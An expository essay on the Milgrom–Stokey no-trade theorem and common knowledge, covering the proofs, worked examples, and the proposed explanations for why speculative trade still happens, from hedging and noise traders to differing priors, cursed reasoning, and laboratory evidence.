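# The Milgrom–Stokey no-trade theorem and the puzzle of speculative trade

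## What the theorem says and why it holds

In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a no-trade theorem about speculative trade, which is trade whose only motive is to profit from a different estimate of what an asset or a bet will pay. Roughly, if rational people have already made every exchange that could leave some of them better off and none worse off, and each then learns something in private, the new information gives them no reason to trade again. After that, anyone who proposes a trade can only be hoping for a good bet, and the others, knowing this, turn it down. Levin (2006) writes in the lecture notes *Knowledge and Equilibrium* that the result "seems nearly impossible to square with the enormous volume of trade" on real financial markets.

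*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. If the report predicts a poor harvest, the trader could expect grain prices to rise, buy grain futures (contracts that fix today the price of grain for later delivery), and sell them at a profit once the news is out. Or the trader could reason that the futures price already reflects the information in the report, and ignore it. The trader also has to consider that the seller may have a report too, and that someone willing to sell futures at today's price may well have read that the crop is fine.

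### Knowledge and common knowledge

To turn this worry into a theorem, we need a way to write down who knows what. A state describes everything relevant to the problem, including how the harvest turns out and which reports each trader has received. Exactly one state is true. Each trader's information partition divides the possible states into cells, and the trader knows only which cell contains the true state. An event is a set of states, and a trader knows an event when the event includes every state in that cell.

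An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing it, as an example from Levin shows. There are four states and two people, Ann and Bob. Ann's cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}; Bob's are {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. If the true state is 1, Ann knows that it is 1 and Bob knows that it is 1 or 2, so both know the event {1, 2}. But Bob cannot rule out state 2, and in state 2 Ann could not rule out state 3. So Bob does not know that Ann knows {1, 2}, and the event is not common knowledge. The event {1, 2, 3} is common knowledge, because in any of those three states neither person thinks state 4 is possible, and each can work out that the same is true of the other.

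We can test for common knowledge without checking an endless list of "everyone knows that everyone knows" statements. An event is common knowledge if it contains a set F that includes the true state and is both a union of Ann's cells and a union of Bob's. The set {1, 2, 3} qualifies because it is the union of {1} and {2, 3} for Ann, and of {1, 2} and {3} for Bob. The proofs of all the results in this area use the fact that F is a union of cells for both people.

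### Aumann's theorem and the zero-sum bet

Robert Aumann, who formalized common knowledge this way in 1976, used it to ask whether two people, Ann and Bob, can agree to disagree. He assumed a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Any difference between their current probabilities therefore comes from differences in their information. He proved that if Ann's probability for an event, a, and Bob's probability for it, b, are common knowledge between them, then a = b.

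The proof works by averaging. Since the two opinions are common knowledge, there is a set F of the kind just described on which Ann's probability is a in each of her cells and Bob's is b in each of his. If Ann knew only F, her probability for the event would be a weighted average of her probabilities in the cells that make up F. These all equal a, so the average is a. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability would be b if he knew only F. But two people with a common prior and the same information must assign the event the same probability, so a = b.

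The same argument applies to money. Suppose Bob agrees to pay Ann an amount φ, which depends on the state and may be negative, and it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. Then Ann's expectation of φ is positive in each of her cells inside F, so the average of φ over F is positive. Bob receives −φ and expects to gain in each of his cells inside F, so the average of −φ over F is also positive. But these two averages must sum to zero, so it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain.

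The lecture notes *Bayesian Games and No Trade* reach the same conclusion by a slightly different argument, using a football bet between a fan and a bookmaker. Each decides which private information would make the bet worth taking, given that the other must also agree to it. Averaged over all the occasions on which they bet, the fan, who is risk-averse and bets only when the bet looks good, must come out ahead in money, and so must the bookmaker. The notes conclude that "those can't both be true."

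### The theorem and its proof

People trade to share risk as well as to bet. A farmer who sells wheat forward and a miller who buys it can both be better off, because each sheds a risk, and a no-trade theorem should not rule out such trades. Milgrom and Stokey therefore assume that everyone has traded once before any news arrives, and that this trading has led to a Pareto-optimal allocation, a division of goods and risks that no one can change to benefit one person without harming another. Traders then have no further need to trade for insurance or ordinary commerce, so their only remaining motive is the hope of an advantageous bet.

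The model splits each state into payoff-relevant events, θ, and signals, x. Payoff-relevant events, such as the size of the harvest, affect what people own and want. Signals, such as crop reports, matter only as evidence about θ. A θ-trade is a trade whose terms depend only on θ. It is feasible if the traders' total holdings afterward do not exceed what they started with and no trader ends up with a negative amount of any good.

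The traders' beliefs need only be what Milgrom and Stokey call concordant. This means that the traders all agree on how likely each signal is given each payoff-relevant event (p₁(x | θ) = … = pₙ(x | θ)). They can disagree on how likely the events are, so they need not share a common prior. *Bayesian Games and No Trade* gives an everyday example. You think there is a 5% chance that you will lose your job and I think it is 10%, but we both think that if you are going to lose it, there is a 50% chance that your performance review will put you on probation.

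Milgrom and Stokey's Theorem 1 then runs as follows. Suppose that

1. every trader is at least weakly risk-averse, so that no one prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain;
2. the starting allocation is Pareto-optimal relative to θ-trades;
3. prior beliefs are concordant;
4. at the true state, after each trader has seen some private information, it is common knowledge that a certain θ-trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as well as no trade.

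Then every trader is indifferent between that trade and no trade. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, nothing changes hands.

To prove the theorem, suppose such a trade t exists and at least one trader strictly gains from it. Let F be the smallest commonly known set containing the true state. Because acceptability is common knowledge, each trader finds t acceptable in each of their cells inside F. Now consider a contract, made before anyone sees a signal, that carries out t if the state turns out to lie in F and otherwise does nothing. In every cell inside F, each trader expects to do at least as well with t as without it, and outside F nothing changes. Averaged over all states, every trader therefore likes the contract at least as well as no contract, and one trader likes it strictly better. So the traders could have improved on their starting allocation before anyone saw a signal.

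This is not yet a contradiction, because the contract depends on signals (it takes effect only in F) and condition 2 rules out only improvements by θ-trades. Milgrom and Stokey therefore replace the contract with its average given θ, which is t scaled down by the probability of F given θ. Because beliefs are concordant, all the traders compute the same probability of F given θ, so one person's scaled-down purchase still matches another's scaled-down sale. Because the traders are risk-averse, they do not mind exchanging an uncertain quantity for its average. The averaged contract is then a θ-trade that improves on a Pareto-optimal allocation, which is impossible. If the traders are strictly risk-averse, even a trade that left everyone indifferent would lead to a contradiction, because half of the averaged trade would make people strictly better off.

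The step that replaces a signal-dependent contract with its average assumes that people can trade claims on every payoff-relevant event. Milgrom and Stokey note that if some of those markets are missing, side bets on signals may become attractive as imperfect substitutes. If the news is public, the theorem requires less agreement than condition 3 demands. Traders need only agree on how far the news shifts the odds between any two payoff-relevant events.

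People can disagree about θ and still not trade after the news, because they have already bet on that disagreement. If I think a crop failure is more likely than you do, we bet on it before the reports come in, until neither of us wants to bet more. A report that we both interpret the same way multiplies both our odds by the same factor, so we have no reason to change the bet.

The no-trade theorem resembles Aumann's theorem but is not simply a corollary of it. They look alike because an even-money bet on a coin needs one person who thinks heads is more likely and another who thinks tails is. They also share a step, which Morris (2009) sets out in *Trade and Information*, a set of slides on Milgrom and Stokey's paper. Someone who would trade in every cell of a commonly known event would also trade knowing only that event, and if all the traders know the same thing, they have nothing left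 to gain from trading. In Aumann's theorem, two people end up with the same probability. Milgrom and Stokey's traders generally do not, because no one has announced a probability and they commonly know only that a trade is acceptable. They do not trade, even though their private opinions about the harvest may remain well apart.

David Kreps in 1977 and Jean Tirole in 1982 proved similar results for markets in equilibrium. According to *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, Milgrom and Stokey added that common knowledge that everyone is willing to trade can take the place of equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on any particular institution, and it covers a stock exchange as well as two people haggling over a horse. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021) derives all these results and Aumann's theorem from a single result,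 so long as people's information takes the form of partitions.

### A bet that unravels

The argument now depends on condition 4. Milgrom and Stokey defend it by appealing to rational expectations, the assumption that traders draw every correct inference from prices and from others' willingness to trade, and know that others do so too. In a voluntary trade, each party can see that the others have accepted. If each also knows that the others are rational, then each knows that the others know this, and so on without end. An example in the paper shows how much depends on this sequence being endless.

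Two agents share the prior below over a payoff-relevant event θ, which is either 1 or 2, and a signal x from 1 to 5. Agent 1 learns only which of the cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains x, and agent 2 learns only which of the cells {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5} contains it. The proposed bet is one dollar at even odds. Agent 1 wins if θ = 1, and agent 2 wins if θ = 2.

| Signal | Probability with θ = 1 | Probability with θ = 2 | Chance that agent 1 wins, given x |
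|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| x = 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| x = 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| x = 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% |
| x = 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

Suppose x = 3. Agent 1 sees {3, 4} and puts its chance of winning at 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Agent 2 sees {2, 3} and, by the same calculation, puts its chance of winning at 2/3. If both look only at their own information, they bet, and each expects to make about 33 cents from the other.

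The agents still bet even if each considers what the other's acceptance reveals. Agent 1 can reason that if x is 3, agent 2 sees {2, 3}, gives θ = 2 a chance of 2/3, and accepts. If x is 4, agent 2 sees {4, 5}, gives θ = 2 a chance of 5/9, and also accepts. Agent 1 therefore learns nothing from the acceptance and stays at 2/3. Agent 2 reasons symmetrically and also keeps its original estimate.

Under full rational expectations, refusals at the extreme values of x lead to refusals at 2 and 4, so the bet can take effect only at x = 3. If x = 1, agent 2 knows it, sees only a 20% chance of winning, and refuses. Agent 1, on seeing {1, 2}, therefore infers that agent 2 would accept only if x = 2, where agent 1 wins only a quarter of the time, so agent 1 refuses too. Similarly, agent 1 refuses at x = 5, so agent 2, on seeing {4, 5}, infers that agent 1 would accept only if x = 4, and refuses. Agent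 1, on seeing {3, 4}, knows that agent 2 would refuse at 4, so the bet can take effect only if x = 3. Agent 2, on seeing {2, 3}, knows that agent 1 would refuse at 2 and reaches the same conclusion. At x = 3 the bet is exactly even, so two risk-neutral agents are indifferent to it, as the theorem requires, and anyone even slightly risk-averse declines.

The naive bet at x = 3 is consistent with the zero-sum argument because the agents' willingness to bet is not common knowledge. Given their own information, both agents like the odds, and both know that both do. But agent 1 cannot rule out x = 4. If x were 4, agent 2 could not rule out x = 5, where agent 1 would refuse. So agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows that agent 1 is willing. Because the overlapping cells link all five signals, the only common knowledge about x is that it lies between 1 and 5. Over that range, agent 1's expected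 gains in the three cells are 1/9, 1/3 and −3/5 of a dollar, with probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and they average to zero.

Milgrom and Stokey mention in a footnote that their colleague Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, proved that if two people share a prior and their partitions are common knowledge, discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough private information to make it unacceptable. Koessler (2000), in *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors*, works through one of their examples, in which the players take turns announcing whether they accept the bet. The first four announcements are acceptances and the fifth is a refusal.

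### Prices that move without trade

The futures price can change even if no one trades on the crop report. Milgrom and Stokey's remaining theorems concern a market that opens before the news, reaches a Pareto-optimal allocation, and reopens after each trader has seen a private signal. By Theorem 2, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody trades and the new prices reveal everything the traders collectively know. The new price of a claim on θ is its old price multiplied by the probability of the pooled signals given θ.

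Suppose two claims trade at 50 cents each, one paying a dollar after a poor harvest and the other paying a dollar after a good harvest. Suppose also that the traders' combined reports are three times as likely before a poor harvest as before a good one. The relative price moves from 1:1 to 3:1, so the quotes become 75 cents and 25 cents. A trader who began with even odds on a poor harvest now has odds of 3 to 1, and a trader who began at 2 to 1 now has 6 to 1. Both infer the same factor of three from the price change, and neither has to know anything about the other's wealth, tastes or prior opinions. Milgrom and Stokey count this as an advantage over earlier models, where traders saw a single price level and had to separate the news in it from everything else that moves supply and demand.

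There may be other equilibria in which prices reveal less. Theorem 3 covers them too, provided that traders are strictly risk-averse, have smooth utility functions, and each hold some of every good. In any such equilibrium the price change "swamps" each trader's own signal, so someone who knows how prices have moved learns nothing more about θ from the private report. A risk-averse trader adjusts their holdings until the odds of two events, weighted by the value of an extra dollar in each, equal the ratio of the prices of claims on them. This holds both before and after the news. Since no one has traded, the value of an extra dollar in each event hasn't changed, so the trader's odds must have changed by the same factor as relative prices. The grain trader could therefore work out the new odds from the old odds and the price change, without the report.

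Under the conditions of Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, private information is worth nothing even to its owner. They argue that with rational expectations, even a small trader who tries to use new information puts it into the price. Most economists before 1982 had thought otherwise. Jack Hirshleifer and John Marshall had argued that a person with private information can speculate at virtually unchanged prices, because one person is too small to move the market.

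How does the report get into the price if its owner neither trades on it nor pays attention to it? Milgrom and Stokey reply that only a model of price formation could settle this, and that their theorem holds in every such model with rational expectations. The blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that rational expectations leave such a model nothing to explain, since under that assumption every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. This is a problem for Theorems 2 and 3, which describe equilibrium prices but not how the market reaches them, though not for Theorem 1, whose proof does not use prices. Theorem 1 raises a different question, which Milgrom and Stokey, following Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz among others, ask at the end of their paper and leave open: "Why do traders bother to gather information if they cannot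 profit from it?"

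## Explanations that keep traders rational: hedging, noise traders and different priors

People do speculate, so at least one assumption behind the no-trade theorem must be false. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, set out the candidates. Tirole considers a market in which one trader's gain is another's loss and nobody's existing wealth moves with the asset, so nobody can use it as insurance. There, as in Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, traders who share a prior and have rational expectations cannot expect to gain from trading. Speculation therefore requires at least one of the following:

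- some traders enjoy risk;
- traders hold different priors;
- some traders are irrational, or buy or sell a fixed amount whatever the price;
- some traders already hold risky positions and want to insure them.

A taste for risk may explain betting at the races, but most theories of financial markets rely on the other three explanations. Traders who want insurance and traders who ignore the price both accept an expected loss in money, so others can expect to gain. In one of Tirole's examples, owners sell a fixed quantity x of an asset at any price. Risk-averse, equally well-informed buyers together buy k units for each dollar by which the price falls below the asset's expected value. The price settles x/k dollars below that value, so the buyers expect a total gain of x²/k dollars at the sellers' expense. The sellers may have sensible reasons for selling, and Tirole warns against calling them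 irrational before a fuller model explains their behavior.

### Who pays for information

Milgrom and Stokey's closing question, why traders gather information, goes back to a paradox that Grossman and Stiglitz set out in 1980 in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Suppose it costs money to find out what an asset is likely to pay, and the price reveals everything informed traders know. Then nobody will pay for the information, because anyone can read it off the price for free. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information and it becomes worthwhile for someone to buy some, so the market has no equilibrium.

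Grossman and Stiglitz escape the paradox by letting the supply of the asset vary at random. Uninformed traders cannot see the supply, so when the price is high they cannot tell whether the news is good or few units are for sale. This noise protects part of the informed traders' advantage, and people buy information until the advantage just covers its cost. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve exactly, if some traders buy the information and others do not, then

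1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the information, c is the cost of the information, and a measures the traders' risk aversion. The quality of the information, n, is the variance in the asset's payoff it explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because more noise makes information more profitable, so more people buy it until the price is as informative as before.

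Random supply is a mathematical device that later models replaced with people. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) describe a market maker, a dealer who offers to buy at one posted price (the bid) and sell at a higher one (the ask). Some customers know more than the dealer. The others trade for personal reasons, such as a promotion, a lost job or a death in the family. The dealer cannot tell the two groups apart, and competition holds the dealer's expected profit on each trade to zero.

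Suppose that an asset is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and that 20% of customers know its value. The other 80% are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the price. Out of 100 customers, the dealer can expect 10 informed buyers and 40 uninformed ones. If the ask is A, the dealer loses 100 − A on each informed buyer and gains A − 50 on average on each uninformed buyer. To break even, the dealer needs 10(100 − A) = 40(A − 50), so A = 60. By the same reasoning, the bid is 40. Each informed customer gains 40 and each uninformed customer loses 10 on average, so the 20 informed customers gain the 800 that the 80 uninformed customers lose.

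The same calculation for other shares of informed customers gives:

| Informed share | Bid | Ask | Gain per informed trade | Loss per uninformed trade | Total transfer per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 800 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 10 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 800 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

As the informed share nears 100%, the gains from trading on information vanish, because hardly any uninformed customers are left to pay for them. In practice trade may stop much sooner, since few people will sell however low the price. Suppose instead the uninformed customers' personal valuations of the asset are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and they trade only when the quote suits them. With 20% informed, the dealer then has to bid 37.5 and ask 62.5. Once half the customers are informed, the break-even quotes reach 0 and 100 and nobody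 trades. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a market that closes this way stays closed until the information comes out some other way, because there are no trades to reveal it.

The model also shows how a private report gets into the price, which Milgrom and Stokey left open. In the example with 20% informed, a purchase at 60 raises the dealer's estimate of the asset's value to 60, because the buyer may know something. If the next customer also buys, the price is about 69. The report enters the price one trade at a time, and its owner earns some profit along the way. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built a related model in which a single risk-neutral insider trades among "noise traders", whose orders are random and unrelated to the asset's value.

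None of this contradicts the no-trade theorem. Glosten and Milgrom cite it when they note that if all the customers in their model had the same personal need for the asset, the dealer would have to set the quotes so far apart that nobody would trade.

### Is there enough hedging?

This account needs enough people who are willing to lose, and it is not obvious who they are. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, note that a sudden need for cash explains selling better than buying, yet noise traders in the models are usually equally likely to do either. Insurance is a plausible reason to trade a stock index or a foreign currency, but a much weaker reason to trade one company's shares, because other shares carry nearly the same risk.

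The economist Stephen Ross objected in 1989 that people trade far more than hedging and the gradual rebalancing of portfolios can explain. In 1992, turnover on the New York Stock Exchange was 48%, so shares worth about half the market changed hands in a year. There is no convincing theoretical figure to compare this with, so it is hard to say how much trading would be too much.

How much investors spend is perhaps better evidence than how often they trade. French (2008), in *The Cost of Active Investing*, added up the fees, expenses and trading costs of investing in American shares, and subtracted what people would have paid if everyone had held the market. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year from 1980 to 2006. People who wanted only to hedge or rebalance would have little reason to pay this, since it is the price of trying to beat the market. Before costs, one active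 investor's trading gain is another's loss, so active investors as a group must trail the market after costs.

French's data weaken the explanation that amateurs pay for the professionals' gains. Individuals' direct holdings fell from 47.9% of the market in 1980 to 21.5% in 2007, while spending on the search for superior returns barely changed as a share of the market. A growing number of professionals were therefore competing to profit from the mistakes of a shrinking group of amateurs.

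The best reply to the volume objection relies on those professionals. In *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare* (1994, published in final form in 1997), Dow and Gorton model investors who hire managers to look for mispriced shares. When a manager looks hard and finds none, the best course is not to trade. But the client cannot distinguish "actively doing nothing" from "simply doing nothing", so some managers trade anyway, with no reason to prefer one share to another. This makes them noise traders, though everyone in the model is rational.

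Their trades can be large compared with the amount of hedging in the market, so a little hedging can support a lot of volume. These trades lower the return on managed money, and part of the lost return goes to people who trade to hedge. Hedging becomes cheaper, so people do more of it, and informed managers can earn more. In some cases everyone is better off.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Dow and Gorton report that institutional ownership helps to explain turnover on the New York exchange after allowing for commissions, which fits the theory but does not show that managers' incentives cause the trading. French finds that households moved their money into funds, as the theory would suggest, but also that institutions moved much of theirs into passive portfolios while trading volume rose sharply. He estimates that the typical investor would have earned 0.67 percentage points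 a year more by holding the market, which is hard to reconcile with clients hiring their managers on the best available terms.

### Traders who read the news differently

Traders with different priors can trade without any of them expecting a loss. But they will already have bet on any disagreement about how likely an event is. For news to make them trade again, they must disagree about what the news means, which is to say that their beliefs are not concordant.

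Suppose Ann and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that a company will win a contract, and consider a claim that pays 100 if it does. Both value the claim at 50, so they have no reason to trade. Then a newspaper reports that the company will win. Ann thinks such reports are right 80% of the time, whatever the outcome, and Bob thinks they are uninformative. Ann now values the claim at 80, and Bob still values it at 50. If Ann buys it from Bob for 65, each expects to gain 15. Both have read the same newspaper, and each can know how the other reasons, so their willingness to trade can be common knowledge.

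This explains why people keep trading, which hedging explains poorly. Each new report can give Ann and Bob a new reason to trade. In the 2009 slides, Morris argues that the volume of trade on financial markets is too large to explain without differences in belief, and concludes that economists should drop the common prior when they model those markets.

Different priors can also raise a price above what anyone thinks the asset will pay. Michael Harrison and David Kreps, whose 1978 work Tirole takes up, call investors speculative if they would pay more for an asset when they can resell it than when they must hold it forever. Suppose there are many Anns and many Bobs, all risk-neutral and with plenty of cash, and nobody can sell short (sell a borrowed asset to bet on a fall). If the newspaper predicts the company will win, the Anns will pay 80. If it predicts a loss, the Anns value the claim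 at 20, but the Bobs will still pay 50. Everyone agrees the two reports are equally likely, so the claim sells for 65 before the newspaper comes out, even though everyone thinks it is worth only 50 if held to the end.

With a common prior, Tirole finds that such a premium can survive only if traders look no further ahead than the next period's price. In his example of such a market, a trader who planned over the whole horizon would want to take the profit and leave at some date, but a finite number of traders cannot all do that. If traders plan this way, the price equals each trader's estimate of the dividends, whether or not short sales are possible.

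Whether different priors lead to trade also depends on which contracts people can make. If Ann and Bob could have signed a contract that depended on the newspaper report as well as on the outcome, they would have placed their bet before the report came out, and the report would have caused no further trade. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions on beliefs for no trade in different trading environments. The conditions depend on whether an allocation is efficient before people receive private information, after each person has received some, or once all of it is public.

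### Common priors and agreeable bets

People with a common prior cannot openly agree to bet. The converse also holds when there are finitely many states. If there is no agreeable bet, meaning one from which every party expects to gain in every state, then a common prior exists. Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, trace this converse to Morris's 1991 doctoral thesis and to independent work by Yossi Feinberg in 1995.

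In 1998 Dov Samet made clear that the proof for two people is geometric. Ann has a set of probabilities for each cell of her partition, and any prior that could have produced them is a weighted average of those sets. These averages form a region of priors that Ann might have started from, and Bob has a region of his own. If the regions overlap, any point in the overlap is a common prior. If they don't, we can find a list of payments, one for each state, whose average is positive under every prior in Ann's region and negative under every prior in Bob's. Whatever they learn, Ann expects to gain from these payments and Bob expects to gain from the other side of the bet.

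The theorem concerns the beliefs people hold after receiving their information, not the priors they began with. Hellman and Pintér give an example with five states. Player 1 can tell only whether the state is among the first three or the last two, and player 2 can tell only whether it is among the first two or the last three. Player 1 initially assigns probability 1/6 to each of the first three states and 1/4 to each of the last two, while player 2 assigns 1/5 to every state. Their priors differ, but once player 1 learns which group the state is in, they consider the states in that group equally likely, as would someone who began with 1/5 for each. The two players therefore have no agreeable bet and behave as if they had started with the same prior.

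Morris calls the converse theorem "bad news". If having a common prior just means that people can never have common knowledge that they want to bet, then the no-trade theorem, in its simplest form, is only the statement that people who can't agree to bet can't agree to bet. Explaining bets by different priors has the same problem. If two people openly agree to bet for money alone, they must lack a common prior, so saying that they bet because their priors differ adds very little. We would still need to know why they read the evidence differently, and in which direction.

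Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that even different priors do not make speculative trade possible if the traders have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Trade becomes acceptable once at least one trader assigns a slight probability to the other being irrational. This cannot apply to every bet, since Ann and Bob can settle on 65 without either doubting the other's rationality. Hellman and Pintér, citing this work, note that "no trade" and "no betting" are not exactly the same.

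### Should rational people share a prior?

John Harsanyi, who developed the standard way of modeling games in which players lack information about each other, held that differences in belief come from differences in information. Aumann defended this view in 1987. It implies that if Ann and Bob are rational and disagree about newspapers, one of them must have seen something the other has not.

Faruk Gul replied that it is often unclear what it would mean for information to explain people's different beliefs. In many models there was never an earlier time at which everyone had the same information, and the prior is only a convenient way of recording what people now believe about the world and about each other's beliefs. The converse theorem does give the common prior a meaning without an earlier stage, but that meaning is only that there are no agreeable bets. This gives little reason to think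 that rational people must have a common prior.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat tastes as personal but not probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, on which much of economics rests, both come from each person's own choices, and nothing requires two people to have the same ones. This seems right as far as consistency goes, since Ann and Bob can each be consistent and still disagree about newspapers. But if we allow any priors, we can explain almost any trade after the fact. Morris sees this danger too, and suggests using psychology to explain where beliefs come from, while still assuming that people learn from others' willingness to trade.

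Experience might also bring people's beliefs together. In *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine model risk-averse traders who meet repeatedly, with the state drawn anew each time from the same unknown probabilities. The traders may begin with different beliefs about those probabilities. They don't need to understand one another's strategies, only to know what they would have received by not trading. If the starting allocation is efficient and trade continues, someone must be doing worse on average than by staying out, and will eventually notice. The paper concludes that "in the long run, all trade must stop."

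By this argument, after enough newspaper reports Ann or Bob will find that the bets lose money. But the argument needs many repetitions under unchanging conditions, and a merger or an election may have few useful precedents. New traders who have not yet learned this also arrive. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that real trade must have some other underlying reason, such as rebalancing a portfolio, enjoying a bet or finding irrational people to trade with, and that once there is such a reason, people can trade on their information as well.

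In the theoretical paper *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, Eyster, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin study zero-sum trades between people who hold different priors but draw correct inferences from each other's behavior. They find that who buys and who sells depends on the traders' disagreement, not their private information. Suppose Ann is more optimistic than Bob about a company, and both can gain if Ann buys from Bob when only Ann has read a confidential report. If only Bob had read the report, they could still gain from a trade in that direction. If they were making full use of their disagreement, they could never agree on a trade in which Ann sold to Bob.

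This conflicts with the usual picture of speculation, in which traders who hear good news buy and those who hear bad news sell. Eyster, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin find that private information often hinders trade between people with different priors, much as it does when people share a prior. They suggest that when people do trade in the direction of their own private news, failure to consider what the other side knows may be a better explanation than different priors.

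## Explanations from errors of reasoning, and what experiments show

People may also speculate because they misjudge what the other side knows. Someone who ignores what an offer reveals can accept a losing bet even if everyone shares a prior, nobody needs to hedge and nobody trades at random. Someone who overrates their own information can make the same bet.

### Cursed reasoning

Eyster and Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005) presents a general model of the first mistake. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. When people bid for something worth the same to all of them, such as an oil field, the highest bidder tends to have overestimated its value, and a winner who overlooks this pays too much.

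A cursed player correctly predicts how often other people take each action, but underestimates how much their actions depend on what they know. Suppose another player has taken action a. A player whose degree of cursedness is χ, a number from 0 to 1, thinks the other player has information t with probability

(1 − χ) · P(t | a) + χ · P(t).

Here P(t) is the probability before the action and P(t | a) is the correct probability after it, both given the player's own information. A player with χ = 0 is rational, while one with χ = 1 is fully cursed and learns nothing from the action.

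In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car has a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and agrees to sell only if it is a lemon. A cursed buyer thinks that a car for sale is good with probability χ/2, and so worth 1,500χ dollars on average. If χ is more than 2/3, the buyer pays $1,000 for a worthless car.

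A fully cursed trader behaves exactly like the naive trader in Milgrom and Stokey's five-signal example. Agent 1, who knows that the signal is 3 or 4, puts the chance of winning at 2/3 and doesn't revise it when agent 2 accepts. Even slight cursedness leads to a bet when the signal is 3. Agent 2's acceptance should lower agent 1's estimate to 1/2, but the estimate falls only to 1/2 + χ/6. Agent 2 makes the same mistake in the other direction, so both expect to gain.

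### Overconfidence and limited depth of reasoning

An overconfident trader may think carefully about what the other side knows, but overestimates the quality of their own information. In the terms of the theorem, this is a difference in priors. Like Ann and Bob with their newspaper, traders who disagree about how reliable a report is can knowingly bet against each other. A cursed trader bets without noticing the disagreement. The buyer of the used car must be making the cursed trader's mistake, having no information to be overconfident about.

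Overconfidence and cursedness also have different effects in large markets, according to a model in Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2015), *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*. Overconfident traders still understand that the price reflects thousands of other people's information, which together far outweighs their own, so trading per person shrinks toward zero as the market grows. Cursed traders neglect the information in the price, so their trading per person grows with the market. If traders are both cursed and overconfident, overconfidence can matter in a large market too. Eyster and colleagues also suggest that cursed traders may pay for information that the price already contains, which would be one answer to Milgrom and Stokey's question about why anyone gathers it.

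People may also see that an offer reveals information but not follow the reasoning far enough. In the five-signal example, where the bet unravels from the extreme signals inward, someone who stops after the first step still bets. So does someone who can follow every step but expects the other player to stop early. This second person is rational, but the players lack common knowledge of rationality.

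Common knowledge can also fail in a milder way. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that if two people's probabilities for an event are common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). In *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996), Neeman lowered this limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. If p is 0.99, Ann's and Bob's probabilities can differ by at most one percentage point. If one of them sells the other a ticket that pays a dollar when the event happens, their expected gains add up to at most one cent, so a small fee would stop the trade.

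Strict common knowledge is hard to reach. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that if a video call has slightly unpredictable delays, no new idea raised on it ever becomes common knowledge in the strict sense. They propose a looser definition that does not require everyone to learn something at the same instant, and they prove a version of Aumann's theorem for it. Small gaps in common knowledge therefore seem unlikely to explain much trade.

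### Markets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, an experimenter can rule out hedging and decide who knows what. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, had students at University College London trade an asset worth up to one pound. Its value was the sum of two clues and random noise. The students first practiced predicting the value from the clues, then traded for 30 rounds. In each round, a student usually saw only one clue and named a buying price and a selling price. After every round, the students saw the asset's value and their own profit or loss.

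In the main markets, one trader's gain was another's loss, so the students had no good reason to trade. In the comparison markets, each party to a trade also earned a five-pence commission, so both could gain. The table gives the share of possible pairs that traded.

| Market | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no commission | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Little noise, commission | 35.0% | 30.7% |
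| More noise, no commission | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| More noise, commission | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| More noise, no commission, both traders see both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| More noise, no commission, one trader sees both clues | 23.5% | 11.5% |

At first the students traded about as much without the commission as with it, so they clearly had not worked out the no-trade argument in advance. But in the market with little noise, they later nearly stopped trading. Losses made them more cautious, and the average gap between their buying and selling prices widened from 24 to 39 pence. They learned more slowly in the noisier market, probably because it was harder to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

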